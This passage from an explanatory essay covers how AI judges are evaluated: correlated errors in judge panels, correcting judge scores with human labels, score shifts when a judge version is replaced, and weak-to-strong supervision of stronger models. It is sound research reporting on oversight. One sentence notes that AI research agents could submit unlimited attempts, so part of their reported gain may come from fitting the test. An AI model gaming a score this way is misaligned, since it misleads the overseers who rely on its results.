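Worryingly, the better judges' errors are more correlated. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on both leaderboards, and Goel and colleagues found it when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models of similar ability from different developers. If the trend continues, panels will become less useful as a check just as people find it harder to spot the models' mistakes.

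However, part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. Suppose several judges are each wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of one another, and the key is wrong on 3%. Where the key is wrong, good judges will usually disagree with it, so they will be marked wrong on the same pairs. Each judge will seem to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and their errors will seem to have a correlation of 0.33. Three independent judges would then seem equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges.

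Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by changing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised ρ only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they report this result for the panel of small models, whose judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Faulty labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time. To find out how much of the 0.56 comes from real errors rather than faulty labels, someone would have to reread the pairs that GPT, Claude and Grok all got wrong.

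### What a panel cannot find out about itself

A panel can't calculate its own effective number, because ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, and finding those errors requires the correct answers. Similarly, most of the triple-point laboratories couldn't tell from their agreement that they shared an error.

The formula also leaves out any bias that affects every answer equally. If every judge gives every essay one point too many, the extra point doesn't vary from essay to essay, so it adds nothing to the correlation between the judges' errors. The formula could therefore count the panel as nine independent judges even though its scores are all one point too high.

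Weighting the judges by how well they agree, as the BIPM once weighted clocks by their stability, doesn't solve this problem. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. On the first set of sentences it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On another task it gained 0.8 points. When judges share errors, a method like this can rate them as reliable because they make the same mistakes. *EigenBench*, which weights models by one another's judgments, has the same risk.

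People who use AI panels can divide the work as UTC does, with many cheap judges doing most of it and a few trusted checks, such as human labels, correcting them. The fountains can check the average while running only part of the time, and a trusted check on AI judges could likewise cover only a sample of the answers. But the sample has to include answers on which the judges agree, as it did in *Damage Predicts Recovery*. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no unanimous mistakes. A person who reviewed all 681 disagreements could have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would not have seen the other 29.

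## Calibrating an AI judge against human labels

When a laboratory calibrates a dairy's thermometer, it sends back a list of corrections. The closest equivalent for an AI judge is a set of error rates. People label a sample of the answers the judge has scored, and researchers use those labels to correct the judge's scores on thousands of answers that nobody has read.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from a chatbot and wants to know what share of them are correct. An AI judge passes or fails each answer. The company can afford to have people mark 200 randomly chosen answers as correct or incorrect, and it compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers it fails.

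Say the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.6, and the judge passes 70% of the 10,000. It passes nine in ten correct answers but also four in ten incorrect ones. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then 0.7 = 0.9θ + 0.4(1 − θ), so θ is 0.6. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general formula in 1978, for tests that screen people for disease:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

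Here it gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction because raw scores overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The judge above would give 40% to a chatbot that got everything wrong and 90% to one that got everything right, so a real improvement of ten points would raise the score by only five.

The formula still works if the chatbot gets worse. Suppose only 20% of next month's answers are correct. The judge passes 50% of all the answers, and the formula gives 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

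The calibration fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a second chatbot writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge's specificity is only 0.5. If the judge passes 70% of this chatbot's answers too, the true rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. A company that reused the first chatbot's calibration would report 60% for both and miss the ten-point difference.

### Estimating the judge's error directly

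*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. It uses the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled answers:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of all the answers and 71% of the labelled ones, while people pass 61% of the labelled ones. The estimated human pass rate for all the answers is 70% + (61% − 71%), or 60%. The same method works for marks out of ten.

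A refinement called PPI++ gives a poor judge less influence. We can write the original estimate as the human average plus the difference between the judge's two averages, here 61 + (70 − 71). PPI++ multiplies that difference by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

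The table gives the 95% margin of error for each method, with the judge from the example, 200 randomly chosen labels and a very large number of unlabelled answers:

| Method | Margin of error around 60% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.7 points |
| Basic PPI | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ (weight 0.57) | ±5.7 points |

With a judge this poor, the company would get a better estimate from the labels alone than from the Rogan–Gladen formula. The formula uses the labels only to find the judge's error rates, not to count how many of the labelled answers were correct, which is also why it can be used on next month's answers. PPI needs labels from the same batch of answers that it corrects. With last month's labels, it would take 10 points off the judge's 50% and give 40%, when the truth is 20%.

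### When a borrowed calibration backs the wrong model

Calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for the next model would save money on human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two larger models read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and judged whether it led to the correct choice. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

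Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and treated Qwen as the established model, with labels, and Gemma as a newcomer without any. In biology, Gemma was in fact right more often, by 76.6% to 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
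| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.2 | +13.3 |

With the borrowed calibration, the 95% intervals were entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen calibrations gave intervals about 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its intervals in the table's last row did not include the true value.

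The problem was mostly in sensitivity, the share of correct answers a judge passes. The Mistral judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The Gemma 4 judge was almost as uneven, and it passed a smaller share of correct answers from a model in its own family.

The raw scores already had the wrong winner, so the borrowed calibration did not cause the reversal, but it made the mistake look more convincing. When both models share one calibration, the specificity in the formula's numerator cancels, and the estimated lead is the raw lead divided by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For Mistral on Qwen's answers, J was 0.38, so the raw lead of −12.7 became about −33. J is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so a shared calibration always keeps the raw scores' winner and enlarges the gap.

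Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. Fiedler asked them to assess the reasoning, but the answer key records only whether the final choice was right. If Gemma often reached the right choice by bad reasoning, a judge that failed those answers was following its instructions.

In mathematics the two models were nearly tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. Borrowing seemed safe because the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but with Mistral as judge, borrowing put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. Raw scores can also get the gap between models right by luck. In law, Mistral's raw scores put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points.

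### Close agreement can still mislead

Researchers who check a judge against people often report how well they agree, then run their statistics on the judge's raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this practice with simulations. The simulated groups of texts were equally good, and the judges had biases such as a preference for longer answers. At the usual threshold, a sound statistical test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time.

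On a five-point scale, tests on the raw scores gave the most false findings when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 (1 is perfect), a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors make a judge's bias harder to detect. A more precise judge with the same bias agrees better with people, but with less noise, its bias can look like a real difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, closer agreement did reduce the risk, but tests could still give false findings 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81.

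Arawjo also tried real data, using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had marked every essay, and their marks did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges from six companies then marked the essays, and Arawjo averaged their marks. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the raters was 0.66, which usually counts as "substantial". But the judges' marks differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 5,000 times. The judges marked essays about being busy 0.15 points too high, on a scale from 1 to 5, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

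After a PPI correction based on the 120 sampled essays, p was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, and it produced a false finding in 5% of them. Arawjo picked the four topics because the raters' averages were so close, so the example shows that such errors happen with real judges but not how often. The correction worked because people had marked essays on every topic, so it could allow for a different bias in each.

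Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group, chosen at random, and none of them may be labels that someone used to improve the judge. How much the judge then adds depends on r, the correlation between its scores and people's. With n labelled texts out of N, the labels are worth

n/(1 − r²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. If r² is 0.4, which is Arawjo's suggested minimum, then 30 labels among 300 texts are worth about 47. The judge has marked 300 texts and saved people from marking 17.

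### Does the reference material behave like real samples?

Qwen's labelled answers were a poor reference for judging Gemma's. Laboratory medicine calls this fault non-commutability. Hospital laboratories calibrate blood tests with reference materials, which manufacturers process so that every vial is alike and keeps well. A reference material is *commutable* if a given amount of the substance being measured produces the same response in it as in patients' samples, across different measuring systems (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025, *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*). A material can be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another.

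Linsinger and colleagues studied three reference materials for metals in blood. The producers had burst the blood cells, added metals and freeze-dried the result. Most of the laboratories that established the official values dissolved the material in acid before measuring it, whereas hospital laboratories usually dilute the blood. Suppose the two methods differ by 3% on patients' blood but by 10% on the reference material. A hospital that calibrated with the material would correct its patients' results by 10% instead of 3%, introducing an error of about 7%.

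To check for this, Linsinger and colleagues had laboratories measure 42 samples of human blood and 18 vials of reference material in random order, by both methods. Most comparisons showed no significant discrepancy, but many were classed as "inconclusive" because the uncertainty was too large to rule out one that would matter. For lead at the middle concentration, one of the dilution methods failed.

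Calibrating tests with a commutable material can make their results agree much more closely. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, calibration reduced the disagreement between tests of soluble transferrin receptor, a blood protein, in the same patient's sample from 1.6 to 8.1 mg per litre down to 0.5 to 2.0. But laboratories do not routinely check for commutability, according to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, which found that whole blood distorted readings of the virus standard.

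A labelled test set is a reference material for AI judges, and its makers often process it too. They may drop borderline answers or plant errors in known places. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes giving a judge a verified chemistry report along with copies that each have one altered fact. In a small trial, ChatGPT detected three of five alterations when asked simply to evaluate the results. Planting errors makes the answer key reliable, just as adding metal to blood produces a sample with a known concentration. But a judge that catches a wrong unit in an altered report may still miss the mistakes an AI model makes when writing its own report.

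The obvious check is to label some of the new model's answers and see whether the judge's error rates have changed. Older guidelines recommended a version of this check in which a material passes if it lies within the scatter of the patients' samples. Linsinger and colleagues warn against this version because almost any material passes when the scatter is large. They prefer to decide in advance how large a discrepancy is tolerable, given the purpose of the test. By that standard, Fiedler's comparison of the judge's J in mathematics was inconclusive.

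A conclusive check takes many labels. To measure the difference between a specificity of 0.6 and one of 0.5 to within ten points, people would need to label about 190 incorrect answers from each model. If a model is right 60% of the time, that means labelling about 470 of its answers, which is enough to measure its accuracy to within 4.4 points without a judge. Fiedler also notes that checking cancels part of the saving from a shared calibration. Borrowing a calibration makes sense mainly when one check can serve many later evaluations of the same models.

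### What do the labels measure?

These corrections make the judge's scores match what people would have said. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. These assumptions are much more reasonable for some tasks than for others.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, which makes their ratings a steady reference. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, which took over an hour per comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

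Human raters sometimes barely agree with one another. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI models agreed with one another at about 0.6, so checking the judge only against other models would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated managerial advice, and the average correlation between their ratings was only 0.158. That may exaggerate their disagreement, because nearly all the advice got high marks, which left little variation to correlate.

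Averaging more raters helps if they disagree because of carelessness, but not in the same way if the question has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a rater thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic, but the form allows only one choice. If the rater tends to tick "no" in such cases and the judge tends to tick "yes", they will seem to disagree although both consider the comment borderline. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual method selected a judge that did 34% worse than the one their method selected. They point out that PPI has the same problem because it also relies on a single correct label for each item.

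Human labels can be a legitimate reference standard. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not!* (Theodorsson, 2022) lists the references at which a chain of calibrations may end, including units of measurement and values that an international body has assigned to a calibrator by convention. Similarly, a hospital could trace a chatbot's score to the majority verdict of five nurses who follow a published guide, and include the nurses' disagreement in the score's uncertainty. The score would be a prediction of what such nurses would say. It would not establish whether the chatbot gives good medical advice, because the nurses might all be wrong about that.

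Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers often design a test without first defining what it should measure, which leaves each rater to supply a definition. Social scientists who want to measure a broad, disputed idea such as democracy narrow it to an explicit definition before they design an instrument.

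Their example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher has to choose the groups and then list the patterns to count, such as comparing people to animals. Disabled people who read the list might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". If all the raters work from the same list, collecting more labels won't reveal that omission. The error is in the definition, so the judge could match the raters perfectly and still make the same error.

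Wallach and colleagues argue that a labelled dataset isn't enough because it tests only one narrow kind of validity. They would also check, for example, that scores for demeaning text don't just follow how hostile the text is, and that the scores predict outcomes they should predict, such as user complaints. These checks are useful because they can fail even when the judge and raters agree. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must repeat the checks whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which is similar to the commutability rule.

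### Is capability one quantity?

Even perfect labels can't determine which tasks a test should include, which was the METR researcher's worry about capability. Suppose model A gets 90% of Python tasks and 50% of Latin translations right, while model B gets 70% and 80%. If Python makes up more than 60% of the test, A has the higher average, and if it makes up less, B does. Even if both averages are free of error, the winner depends on the mix of tasks, and calibrating the judge better would not change that.

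Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall on their tasks and was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly good at accuracy. An accounting firm and a design studio could reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

A single number for capability would be a good summary if models that did better at one kind of task also did better at nearly all the others. Temperature has something like this property, since heating makes mercury, alcohol and air all expand. Whether capability has it is partly an empirical question, and the answer could change as models change. A general score might distinguish a weak model from a strong one very well and still be useless for choosing between two strong ones.

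Alignment may not be a single quantity. One model might never lie but sometimes ignore instructions, while another might follow every instruction, including instructions to lie. Which is better aligned depends on how much weight one gives to honesty and to obedience. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that existing tests often fail to accurately measure even narrower concepts, such as deception.

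One reply is that few decisions require a general score. Like the potter who could do without Fahrenheit, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about fees only needs to know how often the chatbot gets them wrong. People can define that error precisely and label it consistently. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts scored AI models' work on memorisation, validity and structure. Agreement between any two experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91, on the scale where 0 is chance. The AI judge's agreement with the experts' combined labels was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts on each criterion.

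This reply seems right for decisions that cover only what was measured. The bank can use a low error rate on questions about fees to decide whether the chatbot should answer them. The bank would need other evidence before letting the chatbot move customers' money, however carefully it had calibrated the judge.

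## What happens to the scores when an AI judge is replaced

A company that calibrates an AI judge against human labels may not be able to keep it for long. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report on 22 models that three providers retired, half of them within about 16 months of release. When a model is retired, users tend to switch to a newer version but keep their old instructions and pass mark.

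In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how scores change when a newer version of a judge replaces an older one. They compared three pairs of judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so no provider could alter them during the study. The judges scored research proposals from a fixed set of 348, based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated the papers' soundness.

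Of the 48 proposals that served as test items, or *anchors*, 12 were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The other 300 proposals formed a natural pool. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and the analysis for each stage before they saw any of that stage's results. They made 14,882 judge calls in all, including some to commercial models.

### Origin, order and resolution

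Zhang and Yang treat a judge as a measuring function:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, and b is a constant. The function g turns the total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount and the proposals keep their order. The judge's *origin* has moved, as when a kitchen scale no longer starts at zero, and recalibrating corrects this.

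If a new judge weights the criteria differently, some proposals swap places. Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B gets 5 and 7. A judge that weights the two criteria equally gives both proposals a 6. A new version that puts 70% of the weight on soundness gives A 6.8 and B 5.6. No formula that uses only the old score can turn 6 into both 6.8 and 5.6, so correcting for a changed order requires rescoring the proposals.

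If g becomes almost flat, good and bad proposals get nearly the same score, and the judge has lost *resolution*. Recalibration can't recover differences that the scores no longer contain, so the remedy is to withhold the new judge.

### What changed in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Many people expect newer judges to be stricter. The table shows the results in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

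| New judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old → new | Share of top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.9 → 3.2 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.0 → 3.9 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.7 → 0.2 | 59% |

Qwen's shift towards leniency is clear on both sets. Gemma's shift on the pool is not clearly different from zero, since its 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. Gemma's anchors were a poor guide to natural proposals, much as a non-commutable blood sample is a poor guide to patients' blood.

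The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, a worse problem that its average hides. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it distinguished clean anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor had. The fault was in turning an assessment into a number. Paraphrasing the instructions restored part of the spread, so the fault also depended on their wording. On a separate set of computer programs, the new version distinguished good code from bad almost as well as its predecessor.

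The turnover in the top 30% needs a correction for chance, because scores also vary when the same judge repeats the scoring. When the old Mistral judge scored the pool again, 38% of its top 30% changed. In a second analysis, on 220 of the proposals, turnover between versions ranged from 34 to 52%. The change of version accounted for about 12 percentage points of that turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. So Gemma had the largest reordering that repeated scoring can't explain, although its average score on the pool hardly moved.

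That reordering may well have been an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Someone without those ratings would have seen only that the two versions disagreed.

### Why one correction curve was not enough

Zhang and Yang tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight line. For Qwen, a line fitted to 80 proposals from the pool typically removed about 80% of the average shift. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the item-by-item differences by less than 8%.

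For Gemma, the reason is that the shift went in both directions. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. A correction based on the old score can reproduce this shift only if the old score separates weak proposals from strong ones. The old Gemma judge separated them poorly, scoring every anchor between 6 and 8.

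The 8% figure is less informative for Qwen. When both Qwen versions scored the pool again, the differences between their scores on each item had a correlation of only 0.25 with the first set of differences, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Most of the variation in Qwen's differences was therefore random, and no correction could have removed it.

Another possible explanation was that the newer version knew more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts should have brought their scores together. Zhang and Yang tried this on 128 proposals with Qwen and Gemma, and it narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, which is not clearly different from zero. A placebo made of general statements about the field narrowed the gap at least as much, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the information in it.

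Evidence may still help despite this result, because the facts were deliberately neutral and touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Lists of defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but the effect did not appear in a planned repeat with Mistral. Nobody has tried evidence chosen by experts.

The two versions may also have detected different things in the proposals. Another AI model compared their written justifications for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point, and classed the substantive assessment as the same in 46% of cases for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. No person checked this comparison, but if it is roughly right, z often changed too, which the simple model doesn't allow for.

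### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that users have both versions score a set of anchors before they switch, and ask three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half the anchors the same score, or barely separate clean ones from flawed ones? If so, withhold it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own on a second run? If so, rescore with the new judge or keep the old one.
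3. Do the versions disagree about whether an item passes in more than 10% of cases? If so, recalibrate.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing data from the three pairs, so they tested the thresholds on two more pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and their pass/fail verdicts differed on 12.5% of them. The audit recommended recalibration. On the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and the verdicts differed on 33% of items, which fell to 19% after recalibration. The recommendation was useful, but the anchors had understated the shift, whereas for Gemma they had overstated it. In the other pair, the larger DeepSeek model was 0.42 SD more lenient than the smaller one. The audit again recommended recalibration, but nobody checked the result on the pool.

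These tests did not include the ranking check. In all four pairs with the necessary data, including GPT and Qwen, the two versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself. The full procedure would therefore have recommended rescoring for GPT and Qwen rather than recalibration. Either recalibration is often not enough, or the ranking check is too sensitive to be very useful.

An audit also applies only to the kind of work its anchors represent. An audit whose anchors were all computer programs would have found no loss of resolution in the new Mistral judge.

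### Running the old and new judges side by side

Metrologists also compare an old standard with its replacement before switching, as they did with the platinum kilogram and the experiments that replaced it.

The user of a commercial judge may not get this overlap. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score student essays and lost access to one, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study. A user should therefore have the current judge score the anchors now and store the results.

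Anchors can also become less reliable if a judge recognizes them. The new Qwen judge could identify 29% of the proposals it saw, compared with 12% for the old one, presumably because more of the papers were in its training data. One precaution, suggested by the bureau's rota for its kilogram cylinders, is to keep some anchors private and use them rarely.

Sunkavalli's preregistered study also found no consistent direction of change, though all five version changes shifted the scores. On 977 Brazilian essays marked from 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than 4.5. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would usually have caught four of the shifts, but catching the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

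On average, recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point drop almost exactly. As with Qwen, it improved individual scores much less. Across all the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160.

Newer versions don't reliably agree better with people, either. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models judge how relevant a passage was to a search query. Only 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28% did between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no significant change in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases. Even two equally accurate versions may not be interchangeable, because they can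 be wrong about different items.

Some studies found that a new judge changed the scores but hardly affected the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family scored AI agents about 11.5 points higher but put them in the same order. *WorldCast* (2026) found largely the same ranking with three different judges. These results are compatible with the reordering of research proposals, because both studies ranked AI models by their average over many items, and swaps between individual items tend to cancel out in an average. Replacing a judge is therefore riskier when the scores are used to choose which proposals to fund than when they are used to choose between two models.

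A leaderboard that needs comparable scores can treat each judge, or panel of judges, as a separate scale. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, uses one panel for each version of its leaderboard and keeps older scores unchanged under the version that produced them. Metrologists do much the same when they replace one temperature scale with another.

### Finding out what has changed

Comparing the scores of an old and a new judge shows the effect of the replacement only if nothing else changes. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a new judge from a different model family gave the same grade as the original in only 35% of 40 chat-based exams. The new judge had graded each finished transcript, while the original had updated its grade after every turn. The researchers then had the original model grade the finished transcripts and found that the difference in procedure had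 caused the disagreement.

Ordinary grading software can have the same effect. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) regraded saved results from a test of AI agents after its developers announced a correction to the grading code. The correction was sound, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

When a company monitors its own product, a fall in scores could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores points to the judge. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in 60 simulated runs, and the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, which repeats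 an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

A provider might also alter a hosted model without changing its name. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Zewen Liu (2026) found an effect of GPT-4o's judging in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of eight in June, and attributes the change to such an update. But the effect returned on 27 June, and Liu had accessed the model through resellers, so a fault in a reseller's service seems at least as likely. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports a better-documented case, although the model was predicting properties of materials, not judging. During 18 months of repeated tests, the model's accuracy changed sharply within a day, when OpenAI changed the endpoint that served it.

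People's standards also drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the share that went to the stronger model stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

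A company that checks a judge against fresh human labels can mistake a change in the labelers for a change in the judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one that has people label about 300 new items every week. If those people grow stricter, an unchanged judge will seem to have become too lenient. Having them relabel some old items as well would reveal the drift, because their labels for those items would change. Chen and colleagues found that a correction estimated from votes on other models that hadn't changed cut an unchanged model's average monthly rise from 1.4 points to 0.2.

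## Weaker evaluators that supervise stronger models

A company can replace an AI judge with a stronger one, but the models the judge checks are getting stronger too. If they overtake every person and every AI model that people already trust, a weaker overseer will have to supervise a stronger model. One proposal is to do this in steps, where the overseer certifies a slightly stronger model as trustworthy, that model certifies a stronger one, and so on.

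Using a weaker evaluator to supervise a stronger model reverses a traceability chain, in which each instrument is calibrated against a more accurate one. The fitting precedent is therefore epistemic iteration. For example, people chose the thermoscope because it agreed with their sensations of hot and cold, then used it to correct those sensations.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested one step of such a chain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small AI model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also separately trained the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do (the ceiling).

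Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (result − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student it trains is right 72% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, a score of 0.6. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0. Later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same steps and measure.

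A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned from a huge amount of text, and may have learned much more about the subject than the teacher has. The teacher's labels mainly show it which question to answer.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments on 22 language tasks, student models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of these tasks to an AI judge's work.

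The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers changed the training to reinforce a student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the change raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to supervise stronger models with weaker ones. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict preferred answers, and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, working a total of 800 hours.

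The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so some of that 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on tasks the agents had not worked on, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, gained half a point from one of the leading methods, which could easily have been noise. The researchers tried only that method on Sonnet 4, in a simple form, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale.

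All these experiments required correct labels, both to find the ceiling and to check whether the student had beaten its teacher. Nobody will have such labels for work that people can't assess. A company could measure the gap recovered on easier work, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the result may not carry over. Their models' training data included plenty of human-level work, so human-level ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. Future models will also be good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the students copied a small model's mistakes.

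### When is a disagreement a correction?

Suppose a weak overseer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. The stronger model it trained gives a different answer on 200 of the 1,000 questions. The stronger model's overall score is 900 if it is right on 150 of those 200 and 700 if it is right on only 50, but the overseer sees 200 disagreements in both cases.

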